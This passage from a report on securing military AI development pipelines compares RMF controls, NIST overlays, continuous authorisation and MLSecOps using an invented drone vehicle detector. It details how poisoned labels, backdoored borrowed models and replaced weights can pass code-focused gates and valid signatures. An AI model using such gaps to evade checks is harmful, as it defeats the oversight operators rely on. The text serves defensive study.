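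Teams have to match individual threats to controls themselves. The four development threats share two short paragraphs of general advice, and the list that follows marks roughly 180 controls and sub-controls for models without showing which address poisoning. Some make little sense for a model. AC-7, for example, limits failed log-ins, but a file of weights has no log-in. The model is presumably meant to inherit this control from its platform. DoD describes the appendix as a starting point, not a complete analysis.

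Several of the listed controls would help against attacks on the drone office, though each leaves a gap.

| Attack | Useful controls from the DoD tables | What could still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen data scientist's account | AC-2(12): watch accounts for unusual use; CM-5(4): require two people to approve a change | A harmful change that looks like normal work to both approvers |
| Malicious code in a model file | CM-7(7): run untrusted code only in a protected environment | Code that escapes the environment, or stays inactive until the model leaves it |
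| Swapped weights | SI-7(1): check integrity | Tampering before the office takes the first fingerprint |
| Fake version of a borrowed model | SR-4(3): confirm that a component is genuine and unaltered | A backdoor in the genuine version |
| Poisoned labels | AC-6: limit access; AU-6: review logs | Wrong labels from a labeller who has permission to add them |

The existing controls work best when an attacker has to break an access rule or change a file without permission. A bribed labeller does neither, because they use the same account and tools as an honest one, so the controls are weakest against poisoned labels. To catch a bribed labeller, someone has to look at the pictures. For instance, a second person could label a random sample. The RMF doesn't prevent an AO from asking for this, but the AO has to think of it.

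### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing overlays, which adjust a set of controls for a particular technology or situation, to make the catalogue easier to apply to AI. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) because an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on 29 September. Earlier documents keep their titles.

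NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The drone model belongs with predictive AI, which includes systems that classify things. A draft outline of that overlay (NIST, 2026) describes how NIST staff match known attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue, note which controls an organisation should already have, and tailor controls to two example uses: predicting when machines will break down and screening job applicants.

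Under AC-6, "least privilege", users get only the access they need for their work. NIST's overlay keeps that requirement and explains how to apply it to a model. It suggests that training pipelines, the services that run models and the agents that monitor them should each have their own identity, and that each account should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. In the drone office, the training account could read the labelled footage but not change it, so an intruder who stole that account could not use it to alter the labels. The deployment account could fetch approved weights but not open the footage.

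The outline treats 11 controls in this way. NIST adds explanation to all of them, and for vulnerability scanning it also recommends when to scan, including after any significant change to the model or pipeline. It changes none of the 11 requirements, which is good evidence that the catalogue already contains much of what AI needs. But a programme that applied only the standard selection for systems of moderate impact, the level that the overlay assumes, would miss six of the 11. The 11 are only examples, with nearly 50 more under consideration, and NIST also asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

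The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline postponed the first drafts to between April and June 2026, but in late October that outline was still the newest document on the NIST project page. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The Pentagon will still have to adapt the overlays somewhat, because it selects controls under a separate instruction for national security systems, CNSSI 1253. Adapting an existing catalogue has been slow, but writing a new one for AI would probably take longer.

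### Trying the rules on an invented targeting system

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tests how well existing rules fit AI in practice by taking two invented programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. One was building an AI system that combines pictures, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was building conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Both followed the same rules, so a gap that appeared only for the targeting system probably came from the use of AI.

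The guidance on each of five concerns was rated explicit, partial or absent. The existing rules were generally sufficient on all five for the flight planner, but less so for the targeting system.

| Concern | Guidance for the targeting system | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Explicit | The details are in separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, which a team could overlook |
| Data | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from, how good the labels are or which version the team used |
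| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, weights and software |
| Maintenance | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed authorisation |
| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review to confirm that operators can override the system |

None of the five ratings was "absent", which supports the view that existing rules can be extended to cover AI. Four were "partial", however, which suggests that the rules don't yet cover it fully. Traceability is the most serious gap for security. Lugo and Davis warn that if the targeting system recommended the wrong target, the team might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned data, a compromised model or an untrusted component from a supplier.

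This evidence is modest because one person assigned all the ratings, neither programme was real, and the study stopped before development began. Lugo and Davis also did not examine the tailoring guide, so they tested the rules for buying AI more than the rules for authorising it. The guide would fill some of the gaps, because DoD asks for a model's training background and wants teams to set the conditions for retraining in advance. A team could still follow all of this advice without producing a record that connects a batch of footage to a particular set of weights. The Pentagon's newer software instruction, DoW (2026), has sections on software components, build provenance and evidence for assessment, which may bring ordinary software practice closer to what AI needs.

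Lugo and Davis also challenge the argument that tailoring can be left to judgement. A programme could decide for itself how far accuracy can fall before retraining, but only if someone in the government knows to raise the question. Otherwise the contractor's approach is likely to prevail. They argue that AI needs more prescriptive guidance than conventional software because AI practice is still maturing.

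Their remedy still works within the existing system. They propose a branch of the software pathway for AI, with an annex on training data and a required record linking data versions to weights. Programmes would also have to state in advance what would trigger retraining, a return to an earlier model or a new authorisation. The drone office would go through much the same process as before, but with less freedom to decide what goes into the file.

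## Second view: authorise the pipeline and monitor it continuously

Lugo and Davis's proposed reforms would give the drone office a better file, but the AO would still be approving one version of a system that changes every month. Supporters of continuous authorisation (cATO) want the AO to approve how the office builds its software. The AO examines the team, its platform and its pipeline, and agrees on the automated checks that each release must pass. The team can then ship any release that passes, while the AO monitors the results.

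### Why approve the pipeline

A traditional security review can delay even a tiny change to a system for months, although most of the system usually stays the same. In 2021, a change to one line of code held up a Covid-19 contact-tracing app in a six-month security review, according to Captain Ivan Alexander Chubb of Army Cyber Command (Wills, 2026, *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*).

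An automated pipeline can check that line within minutes and rerun all the other checks with little extra effort. It also records the results, so the AO can see how yesterday's release did. Monitoring should continue under an ordinary ATO too, but the Department of Defense admitted in its February 2022 memo, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, that its programmes concentrated on getting ATOs and fell short on monitoring the risk afterwards.

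Quick releases can also improve security. If someone discovers a serious flaw in the office's image library, a team with a cATO can ship the repaired version as soon as it passes the checks, while a team without one may have to keep running the flawed version until a reviewer is free. According to MeriTalk, Dave Raley, who speaks for the Marine Corps' software platform Operation StormBreaker, thinks that looking inside a container in the pipeline probably gives far more security than a paper authorisation. Raley has an interest in promoting the platform, but the comparison is fair for flaws that scanners can find.

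The AO still accepts the risk under this approach, but has to decide which flaws are tolerable before seeing the releases. Because that decision depends on how good the checks and the people who run them are, the Pentagon makes a cATO harder to get than an ATO.

### The three competencies

Under the 2022 memo, a system needs three "competencies" before it can move to a cATO. The first is continuous monitoring. The team has to feed the state of all its security controls into a dashboard that the AO can read, as close to real time as feasible. The team can review controls that need manual checks on a slower schedule, such as once a year.

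The second is active cyber defence, which means responding to attacks as they happen. The Department of Defense says that scanning and patching are not enough. If a labeller's account in the drone office started copying footage at three in the morning, defenders should be able to cut it off immediately. The AO must also stay in constant contact with the organisations that defend military networks, including US Cyber Command.

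The third competency is a secure software supply chain. The team must build its software on a platform that follows one of the Pentagon's approved "reference designs" for DevSecOps platforms. This is meant to keep out human errors, tampering by outsiders and unintended code, and to produce a software bill of materials (SBOM).

The AO and the chief information security officer of the service or agency take a request for a cATO to the Pentagon's chief information security officer, who decides. An approved cATO has no expiry date. The underlying ATO stays in place, but the requirements for renewing it change. The Pentagon can revoke a cATO if monitoring reveals poor security, if its tolerance for risk changes, or if bad practice leads to an incident. The system can then go back to its ordinary ATO.

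"Authorise once" is therefore a simplification. A team first gets an ATO in the usual way, then earns the right to change the system without repeated reviews, and can lose that right at any time.

### What the team has to prove

The Department of Defense later set out the evidence it wants in its *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*. A team can apply only if it has a current ATO with no findings rated "High" or "Very High". Assessors then look at the platform, the processes and the people.

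For the platform, the team must demonstrate a working dashboard and show which controls feed into it. It must supply an SBOM for the platform itself, export one automatically for every product, and archive them all. It must also explain how it uses the archive when a new vulnerability becomes public. A qualified outside tester must try to break into both the development and the operational environments within 90 days, and again every year.

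The main evidence on processes concerns control gates, the points at which the pipeline lets a release through or stops it. The team describes what closes and reopens each gate, what triggers an alert and how to respond to it. It should also show each gate working, and screenshots are acceptable for this. However, assessors will want to know whether the gates stop releases that exceed the agreed limits, and a screenshot is fairly weak evidence of that.

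The section on people is unusually concrete for a document of this kind. It covers training records, an organisation chart, separation of duties, incident rehearsals, and a working group on insider threats under a senior leader. It suggests paired programming, in which two people write code together, as one protection against insiders. The drone office would need something similar for its labellers, but the criteria don't mention labelling.

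The criteria cover two situations. In the simpler one, a factory builds software and runs it inside its own authorised boundary. In the other, the factory delivers the software to an environment with a separate ATO. The Navy's Forge software factory, for example, builds software for ships that each have their own ATO. The drone office is in the second situation because it trains in one environment and operates in another. It would need an agreement for passing releases across the boundary and getting results back.

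### How a release passes the gates

Suppose a developer in the drone office fixes a bug in the program that draws the model's boxes on the video. Under the Department of Defense's *Cloud Security Playbook Volume 2* (2025), at least one other developer has to approve the change before it goes into the main code. The pipeline then tests it with static analysis and with dynamic analysis, which runs the program and probes it for weaknesses.

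The pipeline then lists every third-party component in an SBOM and compares the list with public records of known vulnerabilities. It also builds the container and scans it for vulnerabilities and malware. Policy checks then compare the findings with the limits the AO has agreed to. A critical flaw in a library might stop the pipeline, while a minor one might pass with a plan to fix it.

If the release passes, the pipeline signs it. A cryptographic signature depends on the exact contents of the container, so changing the container afterwards invalidates the signature. The operational system should run only signed containers from an approved list. Developers make even urgent repairs in the source, never in a finished container, and the pipeline then rebuilds and retests the whole container.

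For deployment, the playbook favours GitOps, in which the operational environment fetches the approved state of the system from a version-controlled store. The environment accepts no direct pushes, so a developer can't bypass the gates to make a late change.

Monitoring begins once the container is running. A small security container called a "sidecar" can run beside each application to collect logs and check for strange behaviour. Under the cATO criteria, automation should shut down bad containers without waiting for a person. If an anomaly exceeds the agreed thresholds, the defenders or the assessor can start a review of the cATO.

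### Hardening the pipeline

Breaking into a pipeline can do more damage than breaking into one application, because an attacker who controls a pipeline can tamper with everything it builds, as the Department of Defense warns, citing the National Security Agency. A cATO increases the risk because the AO has agreed in advance to accept the pipeline's output. Malicious code that enters after the last scan but before signing would leave the pipeline with a valid signature and permission to run.

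The playbook lists ten pipeline risks, which the Pentagon took from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Main remedies in the playbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak flow control | One person sends a change through without review | Properly configured gates; GitOps |
| Weak identity management | An intruder uses a forgotten or overpowered account | Identity checks; signed files |
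| Dependency chain abuse | The pipeline downloads a malicious package | Platform, processes and training |
| Poisoned pipeline execution | An attacker alters the pipeline's instructions so that it runs hostile commands | GitOps, with no pushing |
| Weak pipeline access controls | One hijacked job reaches data or keys belonging to others | Separate environments for each impact level; a clean machine after every job |
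| Poor handling of credentials | Passwords or keys end up in code or logs | Proper procedures; training |
| Insecure configuration | A tool runs with unsafe settings | Settings written as code; least privilege |
| Ungoverned outside services | Teams connect tools that nobody keeps track of | Governance; a view of what is in use |
| Weak integrity checks | An altered file passes for the original | Signing; automatic verification |
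| Poor logging | Nobody can work out what the attacker did | Logs, analysis tools and a dashboard |

Despite its name, "poisoned pipeline execution" has nothing to do with poisoned training data. The playbook's remedy for malicious packages, "platform, processes and training", is vague, given that the cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics reached developers through genuine releases. Elsewhere, the playbook gives more useful advice, which is to take libraries only from a trusted store that has already scanned them. This gives defenders time to discover a bad release before the office installs it, provided the store doesn't copy new versions immediately.

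Clean machines and separate environments would help the drone office more. A training job needs access to footage and often to powerful shared computers. If malicious code in a borrowed model infects one job, wiping the machine afterwards stops the infection from spreading to the next job, but it does not undo any changes the code made to the weights.

### The Joint Common Foundation and the Navy's RAISE scheme

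The Pentagon tried early on to extend this approach to AI. In 2020 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was building the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing models, with the Air Force's Platform One. JAIC said it planned to automate everything from taking in data to authorising the finished capability, so that small improvements to a model would be easy to test and deploy. The platform would also protect the integrity of the data and track its origin.

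Tom Morton, the project's deputy director, said that people had used DevSecOps mostly for applications and that nobody had created general automation for "the dataset work and the model work". The Foundation was supposed to supply that automation, but the armed services then mainly sped up the authorisation of ordinary software.

The Navy introduced its scheme, Rapid Assess and Incorporate Software Engineering (RAISE), in January 2020, drawing on the Air Force's experience with continuous authorisation. Under RAISE, the Navy certifies the development environment and authorises the applications that teams build and run inside it. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Development Security Operations (DevSecOps) Guidance* (2020), an order issued that December, approved RAISE for use and made it compulsory from January 2021 for new software and upgrades on some shipboard systems.

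Under the second version, RAISE 2.0, a platform can become a "RAISE Platform of Choice". The owner of a containerised application can then host it there without a separate ATO or RMF record, according to the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University (DAU). The platform's operators hold ongoing reviews with the AO. Applications must pass gates that include SBOMs and scans for vulnerabilities, passwords and keys, according to the software vendor Anchore. DAU describes the scheme as a route for applications whose remaining risk is low, so a model that helps analysts pick out tanks may not qualify.

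Operation StormBreaker is the best-known user of RAISE. It belongs to Marine Corps Community Services, which provides support services for Marines and their families, and it was the first Marine Corps environment to win RAISE certification. GovCIO Media's *Marine Corps Operation StormBreaker Slashes Software Delivery Timelines by 17x* reports Raley's claim that it can put a container into production in 15 minutes. The AO has authorised StormBreaker's internal cyber team to release software itself, which removes the wait for an outside decision. Marine Corps Community Services (2025) says the platform has turned years of delivery work into hours. Both figures come from the organisation that runs StormBreaker, and they describe delivery speed, not how many flaws reached production.

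### The Army's pilots and Project Gatekeeper

According to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Army Officials Launch New Way to Constantly Monitor Risks*, the Army started its first cATO projects in autumn 2024 with Nett Warrior, a device that connects leaders in the field, and Gabriel Nimbus, a platform for large amounts of data. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, said that officials chose these systems because the teams behind them were unusually mature, and that not every system would qualify.

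By 2026 the Army had four approved cATO platforms, one at a command and three in programme offices, Garciga told Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Garciga said the most successful pipeline, which includes hardware, had gone from two development efforts at a time to 23. Another was delivering code for cyber defence every day with little human review. A policy to extend cATO across the Army was still waiting for approval from the Pentagon's chief information officer, so the four platforms were exceptions to ordinary practice.

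Chubb's unit at Army Cyber Command built a different set of automated checks after the experience with the contact-tracing app. Anyone with a military identity card can upload software, and the checks take about five minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Brent Stone, who leads research at the unit, told Wills that software passing every check is secure enough for "most Army systems at any classification level". Wills was writing for Army Cyber Command itself. Security officials still make the decision, using the report from the checks.

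Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, offers a similar service to companies. Vendors can test their code on an isolated version of the Army's DevSecOps platform before they have a contract. Gabe Chiulli, the acting chief information officer, wants vendors to get a "green check mark" within minutes. He argues that Gatekeeper is safer than the improvised ways code used to reach the Army, some of which he calls "weird janky things" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). David Wright, chief architect at the Army's Software and Innovation Center, says the security requirements have not changed.

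Much of Gatekeeper is still a plan. At launch, only vendors with a military identity card could log in (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The Army had hoped by mid-November to open it to other companies through Login.gov, the government's public sign-on service, but was still working on this on 20 November. Chiulli expected AI models to join the checks in the next quarter, beginning with OpenAI's (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). The models would look for weaknesses in vendors' code. Companies would use their own access keys for these tools, so that nobody else could read the logs of flaws in their products.

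Chiulli describes the check mark as "first initial vetting", after which code can move into an IL5 environment. A programme office still has to buy the software and put it in a system, and an AO still has to accept that system's risk, so the check mark is not an ATO, though a company could easily mistake it for one. Chiulli is also seeking reciprocity with the other military departments, which would spare them from building their own versions. The Army has not yet reported how many products have passed or how many flaws the checks have caught.

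### Department-wide rules in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct of September 2025, the five-phase scheme that runs from design to operations, moved official policy towards this view. For now, programmes still have to complete the RMF's seven steps, so MeriTalk overstated the change when it described the construct as a real-time framework that replaces the RMF.

Instruction 8430.01, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), has firmer consequences because it has been in force since 8 September 2026. The services and agencies must treat their pipelines as critical infrastructure and authorise, monitor and protect them according to the importance of the mission. Testers must attack the pipeline itself as well as the applications it produces. Independent government testers must also check the results periodically, so the process does not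 rely on automation alone.

The instruction also addresses repeated assessments. Software factories have to share machine-readable evidence, including SBOMs, scans and a verifiable history of how they built each product. AOs "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". In principle, the AO for the drone office's operational environment could no longer demand a second set of scans just because another organisation ran the first. But much depends on evidence standards that the chief information officer has to define and maintain on a separate site, the Cybersecurity Knowledge Service.

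Research and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use. The drone office could therefore develop its first model outside these rules and then have to produce the evidence when analysts want to use the model. Reconstructing a build's history afterwards is much harder than recording it at the time.

### Gates designed for code

The main objection to this view is that its gates examine code, while retraining changes the weights. If the drone office retrains its model in April and changes nothing else, the new model will pass every check even if its training footage was poisoned. Static analysis has no new code to examine. The SBOM lists the same packages as in March, and the container scan finds no new flaws. The pipeline signs whatever weights it receives. Once the model is in service, the dashboard shows a healthy container with no unusual network traffic.

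Supporters can answer that a pipeline could include more gates. The office already tests each model on footage it kept out of training, and the AO could make a minimum score a condition of release. Teams could also add checks specific to data and models. But the published cATO criteria don't require any of this or mention models or training data, so a team could meet them all and still release a model that nobody had tested.

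Trust in automation is a problem even for ordinary software. Bill Pratt, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, said in July 2025 that some quality testers still checked releases by hand because they didn't trust automated systems. "You can't automate bad processes," he said, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Advances DevSecOps, ATO Reform to Speed Mission-Ready Software*. Testers would have good reason to keep checking retrained models by hand.

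Instruction 8430.01 closes part of the gap. It requires the services and agencies to define measurable performance benchmarks for every capability that uses AI, check them before deployment and monitor them in operation. The instruction sets no minimum score and does not make the benchmarks a condition of a cATO, but the drone office would at least have to measure how often its model misses tanks, both before and after deployment.

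It also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that a team uses "to generate or test software". If a developer used an AI coding assistant to fix the bug in the video program, the record would have to identify that assistant. It is less clear whether the record would have to include the footage that trained the vehicle detector. The Department of War defines software as computer programs and related material such as source code, algorithms and formulas, and does not mention weights. On a narrow reading, training a detector does not generate software, so the footage does not have to be recorded. The stated purpose of making "AI-driven components" traceable favours a broader reading, but the text allows both.

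The Pentagon's July 2025 guide left the cATO criteria for AI systems to later work. Instruction 8430.01, issued nearly fourteen months later, sets none and refers developers back to the guide for the security of AI coding tools. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has written the criteria since, but if it has, they may be on the Knowledge Service, its authoritative source for cATO guidance. Without criteria for AI systems, an AO considering a cATO for the drone office has detailed criteria for the platform, the processes and the staff, but has to work out alone what a newly trained model must pass before it ships.

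## Third view: AI pipelines need security controls of their own

MLSecOps extends DevSecOps to the data, training runs and model files of machine learning. Its practitioners suggest to that AO that every point where something enters or changes the model should have its own safeguard. Most of them don't object to authorising a pipeline, as long as its gates check more than code.

### What ordinary scanners miss

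A vulnerability scanner finds only flaws that somebody has already reported. This is usually enough for an image library that thousands of teams use, but it can't work for the drone office's April weights, which are an hour old and which nobody else has examined.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that develops free security tools, published *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* in August 2025. The guide divides ML work into nine stages, from planning to monitoring, and matches each with likely attacks and available tools. Dependency scanners remain useful for libraries, but the guide says they "fall short" on model weights, the origin of training data and resistance to misleading inputs. It adds that data scientists know much less about security, on average, than software developers do, so a team may not notice what its scanners miss.

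Testing the finished model does not fill the gap either. In a guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change a model's output, and the output depends on the training data in complicated ways. If the office can't show that a finished model is sound, it has more reason to control what goes into it.

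### Footage and labels

When new footage arrives, the office records the aircraft, the flight, the date and who transferred the files. It also computes a hash of each file, the kind of cryptographic fingerprint that control SI-7 calls for. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same number. The office checks the hashes again just before training.

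A hash can't show whether the footage was clean when it arrived. To check this, Zhang and colleagues propose a "golden dataset" of samples that people have verified as clean, equal to at least 10 per cent of the training data. The pipeline compares each new delivery with this reference set and quarantines anything that differs too much, for a data engineer and a security engineer to inspect. The office should run the same comparison on the combined training set, because a poisoned batch can look harmless until it is combined with clean data.

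Labelling, reviewing and training need separate permissions. A labeller can submit labels but not approve them, a reviewer can approve a batch but not edit it, and the training account can only read approved batches. A bribed labeller's false labels then need approval from a second person, who might check a random sample of the pictures.

The sample gives less protection as the dataset grows. Suppose the labeller corrupts 250 labels and the reviewer checks 300 pictures. In a set of 10,000 pictures, 2.5 per cent of the labels are bad, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.975³⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. In a set of one million, the chance falls to about 7 per cent, and the reviewer would have to check roughly 12,000 pictures to raise it to 95 per cent. Sampling is therefore useful when bad labels make up a large share of the dataset, but the experiments with language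 models suggest that some attacks need only a fixed number of bad examples, however large the dataset is. The reviewer also has to recognise a mislabelled launcher when the sample includes one.

### The training run

Training takes place on an isolated machine with no internet connection, so malicious code in a borrowed model can't send the footage anywhere or download anything more. The office opens the borrowed model there first, scans it for code and converts it to a format that holds only numbers. OpenSSF lists ModelScan as a free tool for the scan. Conversion removes hidden code but not any backdoor in the weights.

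The pipeline also saves everything needed to repeat the run, including the exact versions of the data and code, the container, the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the "random" choices made during training. Even then, a second run may not produce identical weights. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding slightly, and these differences grow over millions of adjustments to the weights. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

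If training runs are repeatable, investigators can check the office's records. If another team uses the same inputs and gets exactly the same weights, the office has described the run truthfully. If the weights are only similar, the result is harder to interpret, because a small difference could come from a backdoor as easily as from rounding.

### Linking a model to its data

Hashes and signatures can link these records into a chain from the deployed model back to individual pictures. One way to do this takes six steps.

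1. The pipeline hashes every approved picture and label file, puts the hashes in a list, and hashes the list. The final number changes if anyone adds, removes or alters a single label.
2. It records the hashes of the training code, the container and the borrowed model, along with the settings and the random seed.
3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. It puts all these hashes into one training record, with the date and the identity of the machine.
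5. A signing service hashes the record and uses a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with access to the secret key can make one.
6. Before loading the model, the operational system checks the signature on the record, hashes the weights it has received, and compares the result with the hash in the record. It refuses the model if either check fails.

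If the model starts classifying one type of missile launcher as a lorry, an investigator can hash the deployed weights, find the matching training record, and use it to locate the list of label files. If the office has kept its labelling logs, the investigator can also see who labelled the launchers and who approved the batch.

The office can also use signatures for approvals. Zhang and colleagues want a data scientist and a security engineer to approve every version of a model. Each could sign the training record after the tests, and the operational system could reject any model without both signatures.

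### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. If the weights match the hash in the record, they haven't changed either. This defeats an attacker who swaps the model file in storage or on its way to the operational system.

A valid signature does not prove that the labels were correct, because the pipeline will hash and sign a mislabelled picture of a tank just as it would a correctly labelled one. It also does not prove that the training run in the record produced the weights. An attacker who controls the training machine could replace the weights just before step 3, and the pipeline would issue a valid signature for the replacement. Keeping the secret key away from the training job stops the attacker from signing other files later, but not from submitting bad weights for signature.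 Of the measures described here, only an exact repeat of the run on a different machine would expose the replacement.

A signature also can't show that someone has stolen the key, or that the office has withdrawn the model. Last year's version still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it to bring back a known weakness. The operational system therefore needs a current list of approved versions as well as a public key.

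OpenSSF adds that signing works only if someone verifies the signatures and confirms that they come from an appropriate source. The source matters because anyone can create a key and sign a model with it, so a system that accepts any valid signature would also accept an attacker's.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets as well as software packages. For the drone office, it would name the borrowed model and its source, each batch of footage and labels, and the version of every library used in training. It differs from the training record mainly in purpose, which is to let a security team search many products at once rather than to document one run in detail.

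If a labelling contractor turns out to have employed an enemy agent, the office can search for every model trained on the contractor's labels. OpenSSF recommends a free tool called GUAC for this kind of search. GUAC can trace a bad prediction to the dataset behind it and find which models need retraining once a data source proves malicious. Without a list of the affected models, the office would have to withdraw every model or guess which ones to trust.

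Most ordinary software bills of materials use one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. OpenSSF says that the latest version of SPDX can record information about AI, but that CycloneDX does not yet cover key parts of an ML pipeline. This seems too harsh on CycloneDX, which added a way to describe models and datasets in 2023. The greater difficulty is that suppliers can list only what they know. Someone who downloads a free model can record its name and hash, but may not know which images it was trained on.

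Instruction 8430.01 moves ordinary software in this direction. The Department of War requires a build history and a "pedigree", a chain of custody that others can check cryptographically. Teams choosing outside components must consider whether the source is trustworthy, whether releases are signed, and whether an adversary might have influence over the project, which are good questions to ask about a borrowed model too.

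### Release tests, drift alarms and rollback

An adversarial release gate tests the model on pictures altered to fool it, in addition to the usual test on held-back footage. Zhang and colleagues would release a model only if it keeps at least 80 per cent of its normal performance under two standard attacks of limited strength. They don't say exactly how to measure performance. Measured by the share of pedestrians found, their defended detector kept more than 90 per cent under both attacks, while the undefended one kept about 70 per cent and would have failed.

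Once the model is in service, the pipeline tracks both the incoming footage and the model's answers. A drop in the model's average confidence, or a sudden rise in the number of lorries, may mean that the season has changed or that someone is interfering. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate baselines for different settings, such as towns and motorways. The drone office might want one for desert and one for snow, so that an ordinary change of scene does not set off an alarm.

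Attackers can exploit the alarms too. OpenSSF describes an attacker who feeds in strange but harmless inputs until the staff get used to false alarms and ignore a real one. An attacker could also cause drift to trigger retraining. If an enemy unit drives disguised vehicles past the drones for several weeks, the office may collect the footage, notice that performance has fallen, and train the next model on pictures the enemy staged.

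Zhang and colleagues call for immediate rollback to the last verified model if something goes wrong, and for a "safe mode" model, prepared in advance, that puts security ahead of accuracy. Rollback is easy when only the newest model is bad. But if the poisoned labels arrived in January and nobody noticed until June, the office needs its training records to identify December's model as the last one trained without them.

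### How the guides differ

Zhang and colleagues' SecMLOps framework, from January 2026, covers people and procedures most thoroughly, assigning security duties to eight roles, from the business owner to a specialist security engineer. OpenSSF's guide is more useful to an engineer who has to choose tools now, but many of the tools it lists were built for ordinary software.

NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) has a narrower aim. It adds AI practices to the agency's existing guidance on secure software development. It recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and track its origin where they can. NIST wrote the document for generative AI and very capable general-purpose models, and it does not cover deployment or operation. A small vehicle detector is neither kind of model, but the advice on data suits it well.

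*AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand security agencies, recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to detect changes, and signing each trusted revision. It warns about the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, and treats drift as a security concern. It gives much less guidance on protecting the training run or the finished weights.

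All four say that teams should know where their data came from and be able to detect changes to it. None of them binds a US military programme by itself. They also partly support the view that existing controls are enough. Zhang and colleagues list ten security controls for their example system, including encryption, access limits, multi-factor log-ins and audit trails, and only one, adversarial training, has no obvious counterpart in ordinary software. Most of what is specific to ML is in their policies, such as the golden dataset and the signed record of training. The disagreement with the first view is therefore mainly about whether teams must apply suitable controls to labels and weights, and less about whether such controls exist.

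### What the defences cost and gain

Zhang and colleagues tested part of their framework on a pedestrian detector, which is a reasonable stand-in for a vehicle detector. They trained it on 2,975 street pictures from German cities and combined four defences:

- pasting patches from one training picture into another, to dilute bad samples
- stopping training once results on separate pictures no longer improve
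- adversarial training, which includes deliberately misleading pictures in the training set
- passing what the model has learned to a second model.

In the poisoning attack, the researchers moved 10 per cent of the pedestrian labels onto other objects, such as trees and street lights. The other attacks made small changes to pictures shown to the finished model. The figures below are the percentage of reasonably large and visible pedestrians that the detector missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates.

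| Condition | Without defences | With defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| Altered pictures, one-step attack (FGSM) | 35.6 | 14.9 |
| Altered pictures, repeated small steps (DeepFool) | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| Poisoned labels and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 |

The defences greatly reduced the miss rate under attack but raised it somewhat when there was no attack. If this poisoning attack were the only danger, they would lower the average miss rate only where the chance of poisoning was above about 14 per cent. A military user might want them even if poisoning were much less likely, because an enemy would choose the moment when missed vehicles mattered most.

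Adversarial training may also weaken the detector more than the table suggests when there is no attack. In another experiment with somewhat different settings, adversarial training of the same strength raised the miss rate from 11.3 to 16.35 per cent, and training took 320 passes through the data instead of 290. Doubling the strength raised the miss rate to 23.65 per cent and the number of passes to 450. An office that set the defences to maximum strength could end up with a detector too poor to use.

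The defended detector also took 47 milliseconds per picture instead of 39, which cuts the rate from about 26 pictures a second to 21. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15 per cent more processor time. Storing the model's numbers less precisely recovered much of the lost speed, leaving the detector 8 per cent slower while keeping 94 per cent of its resistance to attack.

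These results are evidence for the four defences, not for the whole framework. Zhang and colleagues partly credit "continuous monitoring and adaptation" for the improvement, but the accuracy tests did not measure the effect of monitoring, or cover signing, data origin or separated permissions. In some tests, early stopping and adversarial training alone did as well as the full combination or better. The poisoning was also crude, because moving a tenth of all labels makes a detector visibly worse. The experiment included no backdoors, and one with a painted trigger might not visibly degrade the detector.

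None of the four guides measures how often hashes, signatures and approvals stop attackers in a working ML pipeline, which remains an open question. Hashes are already known to reveal changed files, so that ability doesn't need an accuracy test.

### What Congress has ordered

Congress acted before this evidence was available. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains three sections that directly concern the drone office.

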